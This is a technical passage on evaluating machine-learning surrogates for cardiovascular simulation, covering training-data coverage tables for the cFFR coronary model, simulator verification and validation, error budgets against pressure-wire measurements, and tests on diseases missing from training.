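A coverage table has one row for every disease or condition that falls within the model's intended use, and compares each with the training data. The rows must come from the hospital's patients, because a table based on the developer's settings will omit any disease the developer forgot and still look complete.

Suppose a hospital wants to run the cFFR model on every adult whose CT scan shows coronary disease. The patent is a useful source of rows for the table below because it lists many conditions that a generator could vary, including aneurysms, tears in the artery wall and arteries that arise from the wrong place. But a patent covers what its owner might do, so it doesn't show which of these conditions are in the cFFR training set. The table's entries come from the published description of the 12,000 synthetic coronary trees in that set.

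| Condition in the intended use | In the 12,000 trees | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| One narrowing on a main branch | Severity, length, position and taper all vary | Filled |
| A narrowing at a fork | Included | Filled |
| Several narrowings in a row | Up to three on a main branch and two on a side branch; some complex sequences missing | Partly filled |
| Long or diffuse disease | Length varies, but some complex patterns are missing | Partly filled |
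| Aneurysm, including those that Kawasaki disease, a childhood inflammation of the arteries, can leave behind | None | Empty |
| Artery arising from the wrong place | None | Empty |
| Artery running through the heart muscle (myocardial bridge) | No setting for it | Empty |
| Tear in the artery wall (dissection) | No setting for it | Empty |
| Existing stent or bypass graft | No setting for it | Empty |

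The partly filled rows need as much attention as the empty ones. In a later test on 105 patients, 11 of the 21 narrowings the software misclassified were long or diffuse.

For each disease the training data includes, the hospital should ask for the lowest and highest value of each setting, compare them with its own records, and ask how many training cases fall in each part of the range. Five of the cFFR settings describe a single narrowing. Dividing each into five bands gives 3,125 combinations, so 10,000 training trees supply about three trees for each. A tree can hold several narrowings, which adds examples, but vessel size and branching also vary, so fewer examples match on every feature. Coverage is likely to be good in the middle of the ranges and patchy where several settings are extreme at once, for instance where a very tight narrowing is also very long.

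A table of the training data needs separate rows for the vessels around the disease. Ghorbannia, Tanade and colleagues, in *Simulation-based machine learning for real-time assessment of side-branch hemodynamics*, trained on 252 synthetic lesions at coronary forks, but built them in the arteries of only seven patients. However much the narrowings vary, the forks are still those of seven people. Nannini (2025) followed 1,500 synthetic forks with 427 simulations of patients' own arteries, which adds shapes that no list of settings for generating synthetic forks would produce.

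### What to do with an empty row

If a row is empty, developers can add the disease to the training data, exclude it from the intended use, or send those patients to a full simulation. The choice depends on the disease.

Adding a missing disease to the training data works if a program can draw the disease and a simulator can compute the flow through it. An aneurysm is easy to draw, but the reduced-order simulation behind the cFFR labels simplifies the flow, and such simplifications drop details like the eddies inside a bulge. The developer would need labels from a three-dimensional simulation, or the new cases would train the network to confidently give wrong answers. A myocardial bridge is harder to add because the heart muscle squeezes the artery at every beat, changing its shape while the blood is flowing. Adding more rigid shapes to the training data won't capture that motion.

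Exclusion suits conditions that a radiologist can recognise on the scan before running the software, such as a stent or, usually, an aneurysm. The developer must write the exclusion into the intended use, and the hospital must make someone responsible for applying it, because the network will return a number even for excluded patients. The hospital should also count how many patients are excluded. If one in five has an excluded condition, one in five still needs the wire or another test, and the model saves less than its advertising implies.

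Full simulation doesn't depend on a training set, so it can still give a non-invasive answer for patients whose disease is missing from it, though its cost makes it practical for only a few unusual patients a month. It also needs its own evidence that it works for that disease. The simulator that labelled the training set won't help if its formulas don't account for the disease.

### Checking the simulator

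Even a complete table doesn't show whether the labels are right. Engineers check this in two ways: verification, which is checking that the computer solves its equations correctly, and validation, which is checking that those equations are the right ones for the real system.

Verification needs no patients. A straight tube has an exact solution, the friction formula in the previous section, and a simulator should reproduce it. For a shape with no exact solution, an engineer divides the vessel into smaller and smaller cells and watches the answer settle. Suppose the pressure loss across a narrowing comes out at 4.40 mmHg on a coarse mesh, 4.10 when the cells are half as wide, and 4.025 when they are halved again. The changes are 0.30 and 0.075, so each halving leaves a quarter of the previous change. The changes still to come then add up to

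$$0.075\left(\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{16}+\dots\right) = 0.025,$$

and the equations' own answer is about 4.00 mmHg. Fossan and colleagues, who used meshes of one to five million cells, ran a check of this kind on the arteries of four patients and found that their FFR values no longer depended on the mesh.

Validation compares the simulator with measurements. The usual reference for how much validation to do is *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) known as V&V 40. It covers physics-based models for medical devices, so for cFFR it applies to the simulator that made the labels. A network fitted to those labels also needs other tests.

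The standard sets no passing threshold. According to Knudsen (2018), its central principle is that a model's credibility must match the risk of the decision based on it. CompBioMed, a European project on computational biomedicine, gives the steps in order: define the context of use, assess the risk, decide how much credibility that risk demands, gather the evidence, and judge whether it is enough. ASME's *An Emerging Regulatory Framework for Medical Device Simulation* identifies 13 credibility factors, covering verification, validation and the model's relevance to the context of use.

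The evidence a simulator needs can depend on how its results are used. If a hospital uses CT-FFR only to decide which patients to see first, and still measures every patient with a wire, a wrong value delays a patient's measurement by a few days. A hospital that sends patients home without a wire measurement when their CT-FFR is above 0.80 should demand much stronger evidence, including evidence about values close to 0.80, because a wrong value can leave a dangerous narrowing untreated.

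Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, points out that V&V 40 implicitly assumes validation against well-controlled bench tests planned in advance. Later FDA guidance extends the approach to other kinds of evidence. On a bench, an engineer pumps fluid at a known rate through a model artery of known shape, so any disagreement with the simulator comes from its physics or from the sensors. A comparison with patients adds errors in the scan, the tracing and the assumed flow, which are hard to separate. But a bench test can't show whether the simulator uses the right flow for a particular patient's artery, so a model that estimates FFR from scans needs both kinds of test. The Siemens patent also suggests training on pressures measured in physical models, which would remove the simulator's equations from the labels.

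### Assumptions to question

The assumption of rigid artery walls is the easiest to find because developers usually state it. Fossan and colleagues modeled the coronary arteries with rigid walls, steady flow and a fixed viscosity. These simplifications probably do little harm for FFR, since doctors average the two pressures it compares over the heartbeat. They would matter more for the drag of blood on the artery wall at the peak of a beat. Rigid walls also exclude myocardial bridges, in which heart muscle squeezes the artery with each beat.

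The assumed flow matters much more. A CT scan shows the coronary arteries but not how far the drug used in an FFR measurement would open the small vessels beyond them. Fossan and colleagues estimated each patient's resting flow from an ultrasound of the heart and a set of rules for sharing the flow among the branches, then divided every patient's small-vessel resistance by four. According to *Clinical Impact of CT-Based FFR in Everyday Cardiology*, an earlier Siemens simulator set the conditions for maximal flow from blood pressure, heart rate and the mass of the left side of the heart.

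The 70% narrowing from the previous section shows how much a fixed factor can matter. Suppose that the healthy flow in that example, 1.5 ml per second, follows a fourfold fall in resistance. The same narrowed artery in patients with other responses to the drug gives:

| Fall in small-vessel resistance | FFR |
|---|---|
| Threefold | 0.81 |
| Fourfold | 0.74 |
| Fivefold | 0.68 |

All three patients have the same narrowing, but one has an FFR on the other side of the 0.80 threshold from the other two. A simulator that assumes a fourfold fall gives all three an FFR of 0.74, and so does a network that has copied it perfectly.

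Dividing the flow among branches also requires assumptions. Saxton models flow into coronary side branches and assumes that a vessel's taper reflects its healthy state and that local disease doesn't change the resistance of the small vessels. Saxton adds that the method still needs checking against invasive measurements.

The last assumption to question is the reduced-order physics. A reduced-order simulator treats an artery as a line with a radius at each point and calculates the pressure loss from formulas, like the friction and jet terms in the previous section. Fossan and colleagues used 2.2 instead of 1.52 for the jet formula's empirical coefficient when they estimated the effect of disturbed flow arriving from upstream. In the example above, with a fourfold fall in resistance, this change lowers the FFR from 0.74 to 0.70.

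They also compared their reduced-order model with the full three-dimensional simulation on 29 patients. The reduced-order FFR values were on average 0.042 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.034. An artery at 0.78 in the full simulation would typically come out at 0.82, and a doctor would leave it untreated. A network trained on reduced-order labels inherits such a bias. Fossan and colleagues make this point about the cFFR network, which was trained on labels from a similar reduced-order simulator. They measured the 0.042 on their own simulator, though, and Siemens's may have a different bias.

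### Two correlations from the same patients

The cFFR model's developers tested it on 125 narrowings in 87 patients. Its output had a correlation of 0.9994 with the simulator's results and 0.729 with the pressure-wire measurements.

The first number, a correlation of 0.9994, measures only how closely the network reproduces the simulator. Both received the same traced arteries, so if the tracing made an artery too wide, both gave an FFR that was too high and still agreed. They also shared every assumption about flow and physics. The network matched the simulator almost as well on the arteries of real patients as on synthetic ones, where the correlation was 0.9998, so the patients' vessels did not fall outside the training range in any way that mattered.

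A correlation of 0.729 means the model's values account for about half of the variation in the wire's readings ($0.729^2 = 0.53$). Of the 125 narrowings, 38 had a measured FFR of 0.80 or less, and the model flagged 31 of them, a sensitivity of 81.6%. It cleared 73 of the other 87, a specificity of 83.9%. Of its 45 warnings, 14 were false.

These percentages depend on the patients in the study as well as on the model. *Angiography‐Derived Fractional Flow Reserve* cites a study in which CT-FFR was accurate in 82% of cases overall but in only 46% of those with an FFR between 0.70 and 0.80. The same software will score better in a study with few patients near the threshold.

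Correlation also doesn't reflect constant errors. If a model's FFR were always 0.05 too high, its correlation with the wire would be 1, but it would miss every artery between 0.75 and 0.80. The size of the errors is more useful and can be broken down into components.

### An error budget

The differences between the cFFR network and its simulator had a standard deviation of 0.0039 and an average close to zero. The differences between CT-FFR and the wire are far larger. *Computational instantaneous wave‐free ratio (IFR) for patient‐specific coronary artery stenoses* reports a standard deviation of 0.081 for a reduced-order simulator, though not the Siemens one. Other studies report the limits within which 95% of the differences fall, a range of about 3.9 standard deviations. The limits in *CT-FFR by expanding coronary tree with Newton–Krylov–Schwarz method*, −0.144 and 0.155, imply a standard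 deviation of 0.076. Those in *Diagnostic accuracy of noninvasive fractional flow reserve derived from computed tomography angiography*, from 324 vessels, imply 0.071. A reasonable round figure for the three is 0.08.

Independent errors add as squares:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{network}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{wire}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{tracing}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{rest}}^2 .$$

The square of 0.0039 is about 0.2% of the square of 0.08. A perfect network would therefore reduce the total from 0.0800 to 0.0799.

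Two of the other terms have published estimates. Fossan and colleagues quote a standard deviation of 0.018 for repeated wire measurements. For the tracing, *CT-FFR by expanding coronary tree with Newton–Krylov–Schwarz method* reports a spread of 0.062 between two operators who analysed the same scans. This spread includes both operators' errors, so each contributes 0.062 divided by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.044. The remainder follows by subtraction.

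| Source of error | Standard deviation in FFR | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Network copying the simulator | 0.0039 | 0.2% |
| Repeating the wire measurement | 0.018 | 5% |
| Tracing the vessel | 0.044 | 30% |
| Everything else, including the simulator's assumptions | 0.064 | 64% |
| Total | 0.08 | 100% |

The figures come from different groups of patients and mostly from different software, so the table is an estimate. The split between tracing and the remainder could easily shift. If blurring in the scan led both operators to make the same error, their agreement would hide it, and tracing's share would be larger. The choice of where to read the value also contributes. In *Detecting lesion-specific ischemia in patients with coronary artery disease*, the average difference between wire and CT-FFR changed by 0.05 depending on whether the reader took the value 1 cm beyond the narrowing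 or the lowest value in the vessel. The network's share is so small that no plausible mismatch between the groups would make it important. Even if its error were five times as large, it would account for only about 6%.

Fossan and colleagues compared their networks with the simulator, and both with the wire, in one group of patients, which removes most of the doubt about mixing studies. Their best networks differed from the three-dimensional simulator by 0.021, five times the cFFR figure, because they had a harder simulator to copy and far fewer cases to learn from. Against 50 wire measurements, the same networks had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so errors in copying the simulator accounted for less than 3% of the squared error. The full three-dimensional simulation did slightly worse on this measure, though it gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. Fossan and colleagues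 conclude that uncertainty about the vessel's shape and the flow at its ends is the main source of error, and that further refinement of the reduced-order model is unlikely to bring much closer agreement with the wire. Tesche, De Cecco and colleagues (2018) compared the cFFR network and a CFD-based version against the wire, and both scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

An error of 0.08 is large compared with the differences in FFR that decide treatment. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true value, an artery with a true FFR of 0.75 has about a 27% chance of receiving a CT-FFR above 0.80. With the copying error alone, the chance would be practically zero. A vendor who offers a larger network or another 10,000 trees of the same kind is therefore addressing only the smallest source of error. Better scans, more careful tracing and measuring the patient's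 response to the drug would reduce the total error more.

All of this applies only to the filled rows of the coverage table. The copying error of 0.0039 for cFFR was measured in 87 patients whose arteries were close enough to the synthetic trees for the network to interpolate. The healthy-vessel network in the previous section was wrong by 0.24 at a 70% narrowing, about 60 times that copying error and three times the whole error budget.

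## Testing the model on diseases it was not trained on

The error of 0.24 at a 70% narrowing came from two formulas. A developer can measure the same kind of error directly with the simulator that labelled the training cases. The developer runs the simulator and the network on a diseased vessel shape that the training set left out, then compares their answers. Each test shape requires one simulation, and the comparison can be done without threading a wire into an artery.

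A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. A network that disagrees badly with its own simulator on coarctations is unfit for them, however good the simulator is. Agreement is less conclusive, because the simulator may still be wrong about patients.

### How to run the tests

A developer whose training set contains several diseases can remove every case of one, such as coarctation, retrain the network and test it on the removed cases. The result suggests how the network will handle a disease that nobody thought to include. If a few mild coarctations remain among the "healthy" aortas, the test is easier than it looks. The test also evaluates the retrained network rather than the one on sale, and hospitals cannot run it because they lack the training data.

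Ordinary cross-validation is a weaker test. Rubio, Darve and Marsden (2026), in *Accelerated Patient-Specific Hemodynamic Simulations with Hybrid Physics-Based Neural Surrogates*, trained on four fifths of their patients' vessels and tested on the remaining fifth, in rotation. This shows how well the method works on a new patient with a familiar kind of anatomy, but it withholds no disease from training.

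A severity sweep needs only the finished network. The developer narrows one vessel step by step and records the narrowing at which the error exceeds a preset limit. The table shows a sweep for the coronary artery from the earlier example. The formulas take the place of the simulator, and a straight-line extrapolation takes the place of a network trained on narrowings of up to 20%. The calculation accounts for the drop in flow as the artery narrows.

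| Narrowing in diameter | FFR from the formulas | FFR from the network | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 40% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.24 |

With an error limit of 0.05, the network fails at a narrowing of about 55%. The developer could restrict the intended use to milder narrowings, but in this artery the true FFR doesn't fall to 0.80 until the narrowing reaches about 67%, so the restricted model would never be used on a case that needs treatment. The error also always makes the artery look healthier than it is, so it does not average out over many patients as random errors do.

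A sweep can also reveal an upper limit that the developer built into the model. Rubio and colleagues hold their networks' outputs within the range seen in training. This prevents extreme outputs, but the networks then give too low a value for a narrowing with more resistance than any in the training set.

The remaining test uses vessels traced from patients' scans. The simulator still provides the correct answers, so the patients need no pressure measurements, and a hospital can use scans from its own archive. Real vessels have kinks, lopsided narrowings and unusual branches that a generator seldom produces. The test also covers the steps between the scan and the network, such as tracing the vessel and fitting it to a template, which makes a bad result harder to explain.

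### An aortic network outside its training range

The surrogate that Romor and colleagues trained on parametrised healthy aortas had a median velocity error of about 2% on 100 test aortas from the same generator. The error was largest in one with a narrowed descending section. According to the paper, the flow in seven of the 100 resembled mild stenosis or coarctation and was among the hardest to reconstruct from the rest of the collection.

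The training set left out some of the most disease-like aortas in the full collection. Of the first 1,000 simulations, 17 failed or gave unphysical flow. If the others failed at the same rate, about 250 of the 340 aortas left out were excluded because their pressure loss was above 5 mmHg. Those probably included the aortas with the tightest narrowings.

Romor and colleagues then tested the network on two groups of aortas from other sources. One was a set of synthetic coarctation shapes, generated by a statistical shape model built from coarctation patients. The other came from the Vascular Model Repository, a public collection of vessel models made from medical images. The median velocity error was 69% on the coarctation shapes and 183% on the repository aortas. For brevity, the paper reports these tests for only one of its two network designs, and only for velocity.

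These are relative errors, so a program that predicted zero blood flow everywhere would have an error of exactly 100%. The network's 183% error on the typical repository aorta is worse than that. A network that got every direction right but every speed 69% too high or too low would have an error of 69%. Both errors are too large for the predictions to be useful to a surgeon.

### Why the repository aortas did worse

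Surprisingly, the model did better on the coarctations than on the repository aortas, which the paper's abstract calls healthy. A medical label is evidently a poor guide to how much a vessel differs from the training data.

Romor and colleagues mapped all the shapes so that similar ones lie close together. The coarctations clustered in a few areas, while the repository aortas lay apart from the main body of training shapes, most clearly when the map showed how far each vessel departed from the template. A likely reason is that the coarctation shapes came from a statistical shape model, whose output tends to be smoother and more regular than a traced vessel. The model might therefore do worse than 69% on real coarctations.

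Registration, the fitting of a new vessel to the template, may explain some of the difference. It assumes that the template and the vessel cover the same stretch of anatomy, but someone has to choose where to cut a traced aorta at its inlet and outlets. If a scan stops higher up than the template, registration squeezes the template's whole descending aorta into the shorter length. A point that lay halfway down in every training case now lies somewhere else, so the network's inputs describe the wrong place. The paper reports that the position of the cuts and the length of vessel between them strongly affect accuracy on outside data.

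The inputs may also fall outside the range seen in training. Before training, Romor and colleagues rescaled every input to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the training set. A vessel that departs further from the template than any training case produces values outside that interval, so its shape alone forces the network to extrapolate, apart from any effect of disease.

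The experiment does not show whether the error comes from the unfamiliar shapes or from how the vessels were prepared. To find out, the developers could cut some of the 100 healthy test aortas at a different level, register them in the same way as the repository aortas, and run the network again. If the error stayed near 2%, the unfamiliar shapes would be the cause. If it rose sharply, much of the 183% would come from preparation, and a stricter rule for cutting vessels might remove that part. A hospital would face the error either way, because its patients' vessels have to go through the same preparation.

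### Is the limit the shapes or the network?

Romor and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is the range of shapes in the training data, not the design of the network. The evidence inside the training range supports this. Their two networks work quite differently, one passing information between neighbouring mesh points and the other using attention on a regular grid, yet both made similar errors and did poorly on the same aortas. A simple reconstruction from the training flows, without any neural network, also did poorly on those aortas.

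Only one of the two designs was tested outside the range, so the evidence there is weaker. The designs also share a template and a set of inputs, so a fault in the template or the inputs would affect both equally. It is reasonable to describe the problem as one of shape coverage, but the experiment could not have shown that another design does better.

Design did matter on real coronary arteries. Nannini, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Hemodynamic Scalar Fields on Coronary Artery Meshes*, first trained six designs on 1,500 synthetic forks, all made by adding narrowings of 20% to 60% to one healthy person's artery. Most of the networks trained to predict the pressure drop had correlations above 0.9 with the simulator at the narrowings. The researchers then retrained five designs on 427 simulations of real patients' coronary arteries, and the correlations fell to between 0.53 and 0.72.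 Four designs underestimated FFR at the narrowings by 0.05 to 0.09 on average, while the small version of the fifth had almost no average error.

That fifth design, a transformer that accounts for rotations of the vessel, was also the most accurate at deciding which narrowings were significant, at 79%. But it caught only 55% of the significant ones, while most of the other designs caught more than 90% but raised many false alarms. The networks had trained on patients' arteries, so the study did not withhold a disease from training. The patient set also contained only 105 different arteries, so a shortage of data may explain part of the drop in performance. The two studies suggest that a better design can reduce the loss on real anatomy, but there is little reason to expect it to make up for shapes missing from the training data.

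### Brain aneurysms

Accuracy also drops for brain aneurysms. *Graph and Geometric Deep Learning for Intracranial Aneurysm Geometry and Hemodynamics* (Arend, Peroni and colleagues, 2026) reviews twelve studies of neural networks for these aneurysms, five of which reproduced flow simulations. In the clearest test, Sheng and colleagues trained a surrogate model on 984 synthetic aneurysms at one fork of the brain's arteries, then applied it without retraining to five patient-derived shapes. Its mean absolute error, scaled to the range of the data, rose from 4.05% to 19.1%.

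Those figures look far better than Romor and colleagues' 69%, but they come from a measure that gives lower numbers. On a relative error like the one used for the aortas, the brain-aneurysm network scored 19.2% on synthetic shapes and 62.4% on the patient-derived ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise the same network as having an error of 4% or of 19%, so a hospital needs to know how the error was calculated. Further training on four of the patient shapes, with the fifth held back for testing, reduced the relative error only to 37.0%. With just five patient shapes, none of these figures is precise.

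In another study in the review, a network was tested on four unfamiliar patient anatomies. It predicted the pattern of flow correctly but got the size of the velocities wrong in two of them. This error is dangerous because an image with the jet and eddies in the right places looks convincing to anyone who checks it by eye.

Arend and colleagues found only flow surrogates that had been tested against simulations, not against measurements in patients. No study had linked a surrogate's predicted flow to an aneurysm's later growth or rupture. They also suspect that models lose more performance on new anatomy than published results show, because researchers seldom write up models that failed to transfer.

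### A network that also sees the patient's flow

Some networks are given more than a shape as input. 4D-flow MRI measures the speed and direction of blood throughout a region over the heartbeat, but its images are coarse and noisy. In *Generalized super-resolution 4D Flow MRI*, Ericsson, Hjalmarsson and colleagues (2023) trained networks to sharpen these images. To make the training data, they computed the flow in models of patients' vessels, converted it into fine images, then coarsened those images and added noise. The networks learned to recover the fine images from the coarse ones.

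The training data covered the heart, the aorta and the arteries of the brain. To test the model on an unfamiliar disease, Ericsson and colleagues withheld aortic dissection, in which a tear splits the aorta's wall and blood runs through two channels. Every number below comes from the simulated blood flow of a single patient with that disease.

| Training data | Error on the unseen dissection |
|---|---|
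| Aorta only | 34.7% |
| Heart only | 40.2% |
| Brain arteries only | 75.6% |
| All three regions, one network | 30.5% |
| All three regions, networks combined | 24.8% to 25.4% |

The aorta network's error was 12.4% on aortic test data and nearly three times that on the dissection, although the dissection is also in the aorta. Pooling the three regions helped, even though two of them have little to do with the aorta, probably because together they cover a wider range of speeds and vessel sizes.

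These percentages are not comparable with the 183% either. Ericsson and colleagues pass the error at each point through a function that levels off at 100%, so no network could score worse than that. Sharpening is also an easier task. A surrogate that receives only a shape has to predict the whole flow from what it learned, while a sharpening network starts from a measurement of the patient's own blood flow and can still use that measurement when its training doesn't fit.

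The study also includes scans from ten real people. The researchers lowered the resolution of the scans and used the networks to restore it. For the aorta, the best combined network had an error of 34%, compared with 10% on simulated aortas. Part of the increase is an artefact, because the network removes noise that remains in the original scan, and this difference counts as error. The rest could be a real loss of accuracy from simulation to patients, but its size cannot be determined from this experiment.

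### When one simulator both trains and tests

If the same simulator supplies the training answers and the test answers, the test score doesn't reflect the simulator's own errors. Romor and colleagues provide a clear example, because they checked how their simulated results changed on finer meshes. For the first aorta in the collection, the mesh they chose gave an average wall shear stress about 27% away from the value on the finest mesh. They note that an accurate value would need a finer mesh, which would have taken too much computation. Their network reproduced the simulated wall shear stress to within about 2%, but the simulated values may themselves be wrong by ten times as much. Pressure was far less sensitive to the mesh, differing by about 0.2%.

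Different simulators also give different results. According to Arend and colleagues, when separate groups computed the flow in the same brain aneurysm for international challenges, their values for wall shear stress differed noticeably, depending on solver settings and assumptions about the blood, the wall and the inflow. A network trained on one group's results would look less accurate when tested against another's.

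The problem is most severe when both the patients and their disease are simulated. *Machine learning for detection of stenoses and aneurysms* (Jones, Parr and colleagues, 2021) investigates whether a cheap pulse measurement could reveal a diseased artery elsewhere in the body. A narrowing or bulge changes the pressure and flow waves in the arteries, and sensors can detect those waves at the neck, arm, wrist or groin. The study started with 28,868 healthy virtual patients, each with a network of 71 artery segments, and computed the waves with a model that treats arteries as elastic one-dimensional tubes. It then added a disease to each patient and recomputed the waves.

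No virtual patient appeared in the test in both healthy and diseased form, so the program could not simply recognise a person. With three pressure and three flow measurements, sensitivity and specificity were both above 90% for narrowings in the neck and leg arteries, above 85% for those in the arteries to the arms, and above 98% for aneurysms of the abdominal aorta. With a single pressure wave from one wrist, the program detected about 85% of the aneurysms.

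All the diseases had the same form, however. Between its starting point $b$ and its end $e$, every narrowing followed one smooth curve,

$$A(x) = 1 - \frac{S}{2}\left[1-\cos\frac{2\pi(x-b)}{e-b}\right],$$

where $A$ is the cross-sectional area relative to the healthy artery and $S$ is the severity, between 50% and 95% of the area. That corresponds to 29% to 78% of the diameter. An aneurysm used the same curve with a plus sign. Real plaque is ragged and often sits on one side of the artery. A program trained on these waves may have learned the signature of a cosine, and a test set full of cosines would reward it.

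Adding a disease to a virtual patient left the rest of the body unchanged. Real people with narrowed arteries are often older, have stiffer vessels and may have disease in several places, all of which also change the pulse. Each virtual patient had at most one disease. Half of the test cases were diseased, whereas Jones and colleagues put the real frequency of these diseases at 1% to 20%. If 2% of the people screened had an aneurysm, a test with 98% sensitivity and specificity would give one false alarm for every aneurysm it detected.

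The severity of the simulated disease also inflates the score. The aneurysms had at least eight times the area of the healthy aorta, and Jones and colleagues suspected that this made them easy to find. They repeated the test on 5,000 virtual patients with bulges of four to eight times the healthy area. A combined score for missed cases and false alarms fell by 1% to 10%, depending on the measurements used. This two-step severity sweep is reassuring about size, but the bulges were still cosine-shaped and in the same virtual bodies.

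Disease also becomes too easy to detect when a generator makes its virtual patients too alike. In a smaller study of three vessels, *A proof of concept study for machine learning application to stenosis detection*, Jones, Parr and colleagues (2021) varied 25 quantities between patients and found narrowings with a sensitivity of only 50% to 75%. They contrast this with an earlier data set that varied seven quantities, on which a network had detected aneurysms with an accuracy of about 99.9%. Aneurysms disturb the pulse more than narrowings do, so the gap is not all due to variety.

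The case for such studies is that the tube model gets the overall waves about right when checked against three-dimensional simulations, laboratory measurements and measurements in patients. That supports the physics but is little evidence that the virtual population resembles a real one. Four years later, *Deep Learning-Enabled Diagnosis of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Using Pulse Volume Recording Waveforms* (Masoumi Shahrbabak, Youn and colleagues, 2025) still described its work on the same problem as an in silico study, meaning one done by computer simulation. A wristband that screens for aneurysms would need a trial in people whose aortas a doctor has also scanned.

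Developers can make the test data more independent of the training data without involving patients. They can use a different simulator for the test shapes, preferably one run by another group with its own assumptions. For example, a pulse-wave model trained on waves from one-dimensional tubes could be tested on waves from a three-dimensional simulation with irregular plaque. Developers can also change the conditions at the vessel's ends. In one of the studies reviewed by Arend and colleagues, changing the inflow increased the velocity error of one version of the network fivefold, although the aneurysms were of the same kind.

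### What simulated mammograms can add

Simulated test cases are most valuable for questions that researchers cannot answer with an archive of real patients. An example for X-ray images is M-SYNTH, a collection of simulated mammograms that Sizikova and colleagues at the FDA released in 2023. Its digital breasts come in four grades of density, from fatty to dense, and some contain a tumour. Tumour size, tumour density and radiation dose also vary.

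A tumour-detecting program performed worse on denser breasts and better on denser tumours. This is expected, since glandular tissue and tumours absorb X-rays to a similar degree and a tumour stands out less against a dense background. M-SYNTH makes it possible to measure the size of the effect with everything else held constant. In a hospital's archive, by contrast, women with dense breasts also tend to be younger, and their scans may come from different machines, so a difference in accuracy could have several causes.

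M-SYNTH works like a severity sweep for images. A hospital could ask a vendor at what tumour size, breast density and dose its detector begins to miss cases. A detector trained on real mammograms cannot have learned the simulator's quirks, so this test avoids the main weakness of the pulse-wave studies. But the detector may miss a simulated tumour simply because the image does not look quite like a real mammogram, so its sensitivity on M-SYNTH is a poor estimate of its sensitivity in a clinic. Differences in sensitivity between breast densities are more likely to carry over, and a sharp fall in dense breasts would be a reason for a hospital to include enough women with dense breasts when it tests the detector on its own patients.

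## Filling the gaps: simulated disease, real patients and physical laws

When a model fails a test on coarctations or on dense breasts, the developer can narrow its intended use or try to repair it. Most repairs change the training data, either by simulating the missing disease or by adding real patients who have it. Developers can also penalise predictions that violate the laws of fluid flow during training, or choose more carefully which shapes to simulate. Researchers have tried all of these repairs, though seldom on a disease that the original training set lacked.

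### Drawing the missing disease

*SynVA* (Finck, Koser and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of programs that generate brain arteries with aneurysms. One of them, SynVA-P1, uses no patient's anatomy. It generates an artery that forks once and sets the widths of the branches with a power law like the one used for the cFFR trees. In half of the cases it puts the aneurysm at the fork, where the blood strikes the wall, and in the other half at a bend. The aneurysm starts as a sphere with 0.8 to 2 times the radius of the artery. The program stretches it, roughens its surface and, in 30% of cases, adds a bleb, a small secondary bulge associated with a higher risk of rupture. Every point on the finished shape is labeled as vessel, aneurysm or neck (the ring where the two meet).

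Finck and colleagues made 50,000 of these shapes and pretrained networks on about 40,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the networks by continuing the training on real aneurysms. They had 762 real shapes and kept 100 for testing. One network was trained to label every point of a vessel. Another was trained to estimate 13 measurements, such as the aneurysm's height and the width of its neck, from an unlabelled shape.

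For each of the three classes, the labelling score divides the number of points that both the network and the reference put in that class by the number that either of them put there. The final score is the average of the three results. The measurement score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for a network that always predicts the average true value, and negative for one that does worse.

| Training data | Labelling score, all classes | Labelling score, aneurysm only | Measurement $R^2$ |
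|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the real shapes | 50.4% | 51.4% | −0.07 |
| All the real shapes | 64.8% | 86.2% | 0.42 |
| Synthetic, then 10% of the real shapes | 63.9% | 82.9% | 0.45 |
| Synthetic, then all the real shapes | 66.9% | 88.5% | 0.56 |
| Synthetic only | 36.8% | 17.8% | 0.35 |

A model pretrained on synthetic data and then trained on 67 real vessels got nearly the same labelling score as a model trained on all 662 without synthetic pretraining, and a slightly better measurement score. This large reduction in real data helps hospital groups that can collect dozens of cases but not hundreds.

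The real shapes in this experiment all had aneurysms, though, so the disease was never missing from them. A developer with no real cases is in the same position as the networks trained only on synthetic shapes, which had mixed results. They estimated measurements about as well as a network trained on three quarters of the real data, but did much worse at labelling than a network trained on 67 real vessels. Finck and colleagues attribute the poor labelling to SynVA-P1's simple anatomy, since it draws one fork and a patient's arteries branch many times.

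Some of the benefit of pretraining also comes from extra training rather than from synthetic anatomy, because a network that sees only 67 vessels trains far less than one that first sees thousands. Finck and colleagues tested this in a second labelling experiment by repeating the real vessels six times. With 10% of the real data, the score was 48.4% without repetition, 56.2% with it, and 59.2% to 61.9% with pretraining, depending on which of three kinds of synthetic shapes they used. Repetition alone therefore produced between 58% and 73% of the gain from pretraining. With 75% or 100% of the real data, repetition did better than pretraining on any of the synthetic shapes. They ran most settings only once, and four runs of one setting differed by about 3 points, so the smaller differences may be chance. They did not run the repetition control for the measurement task.

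Pretraining on 39,900 shapes from SynVA-P1 gave 58.6%, about the same as the 59.2% from pretraining on 4,000, which suggests that the generator added little variety after the first few thousand shapes.

None of these networks predicts blood flow. SynVA generates shapes without computing pressure or velocity, so a developer of a flow surrogate would have to simulate flow in every shape, and some shapes need further preparation before a simulator can use them. The flow evidence from the previous section is less encouraging, since fine-tuning a brain-aneurysm network on four patients' shapes still left an error of 37%.

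### Adding real patients

Most published studies of synthetic medical images combine them with real ones. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez (2026) reviewed 160 such studies, three quarters of which used generative adversarial networks. For tasks in which a network outlines an organ or a tumour, researchers usually report the Dice score,

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},$$

where $A$ is the region the network outlines and $B$ is the correct region. The score is 1 when the two coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. Networks trained only on synthetic images had a median Dice score 10.2% lower than networks trained on real images. Adding synthetic images to real ones raised the median by 1.2%.

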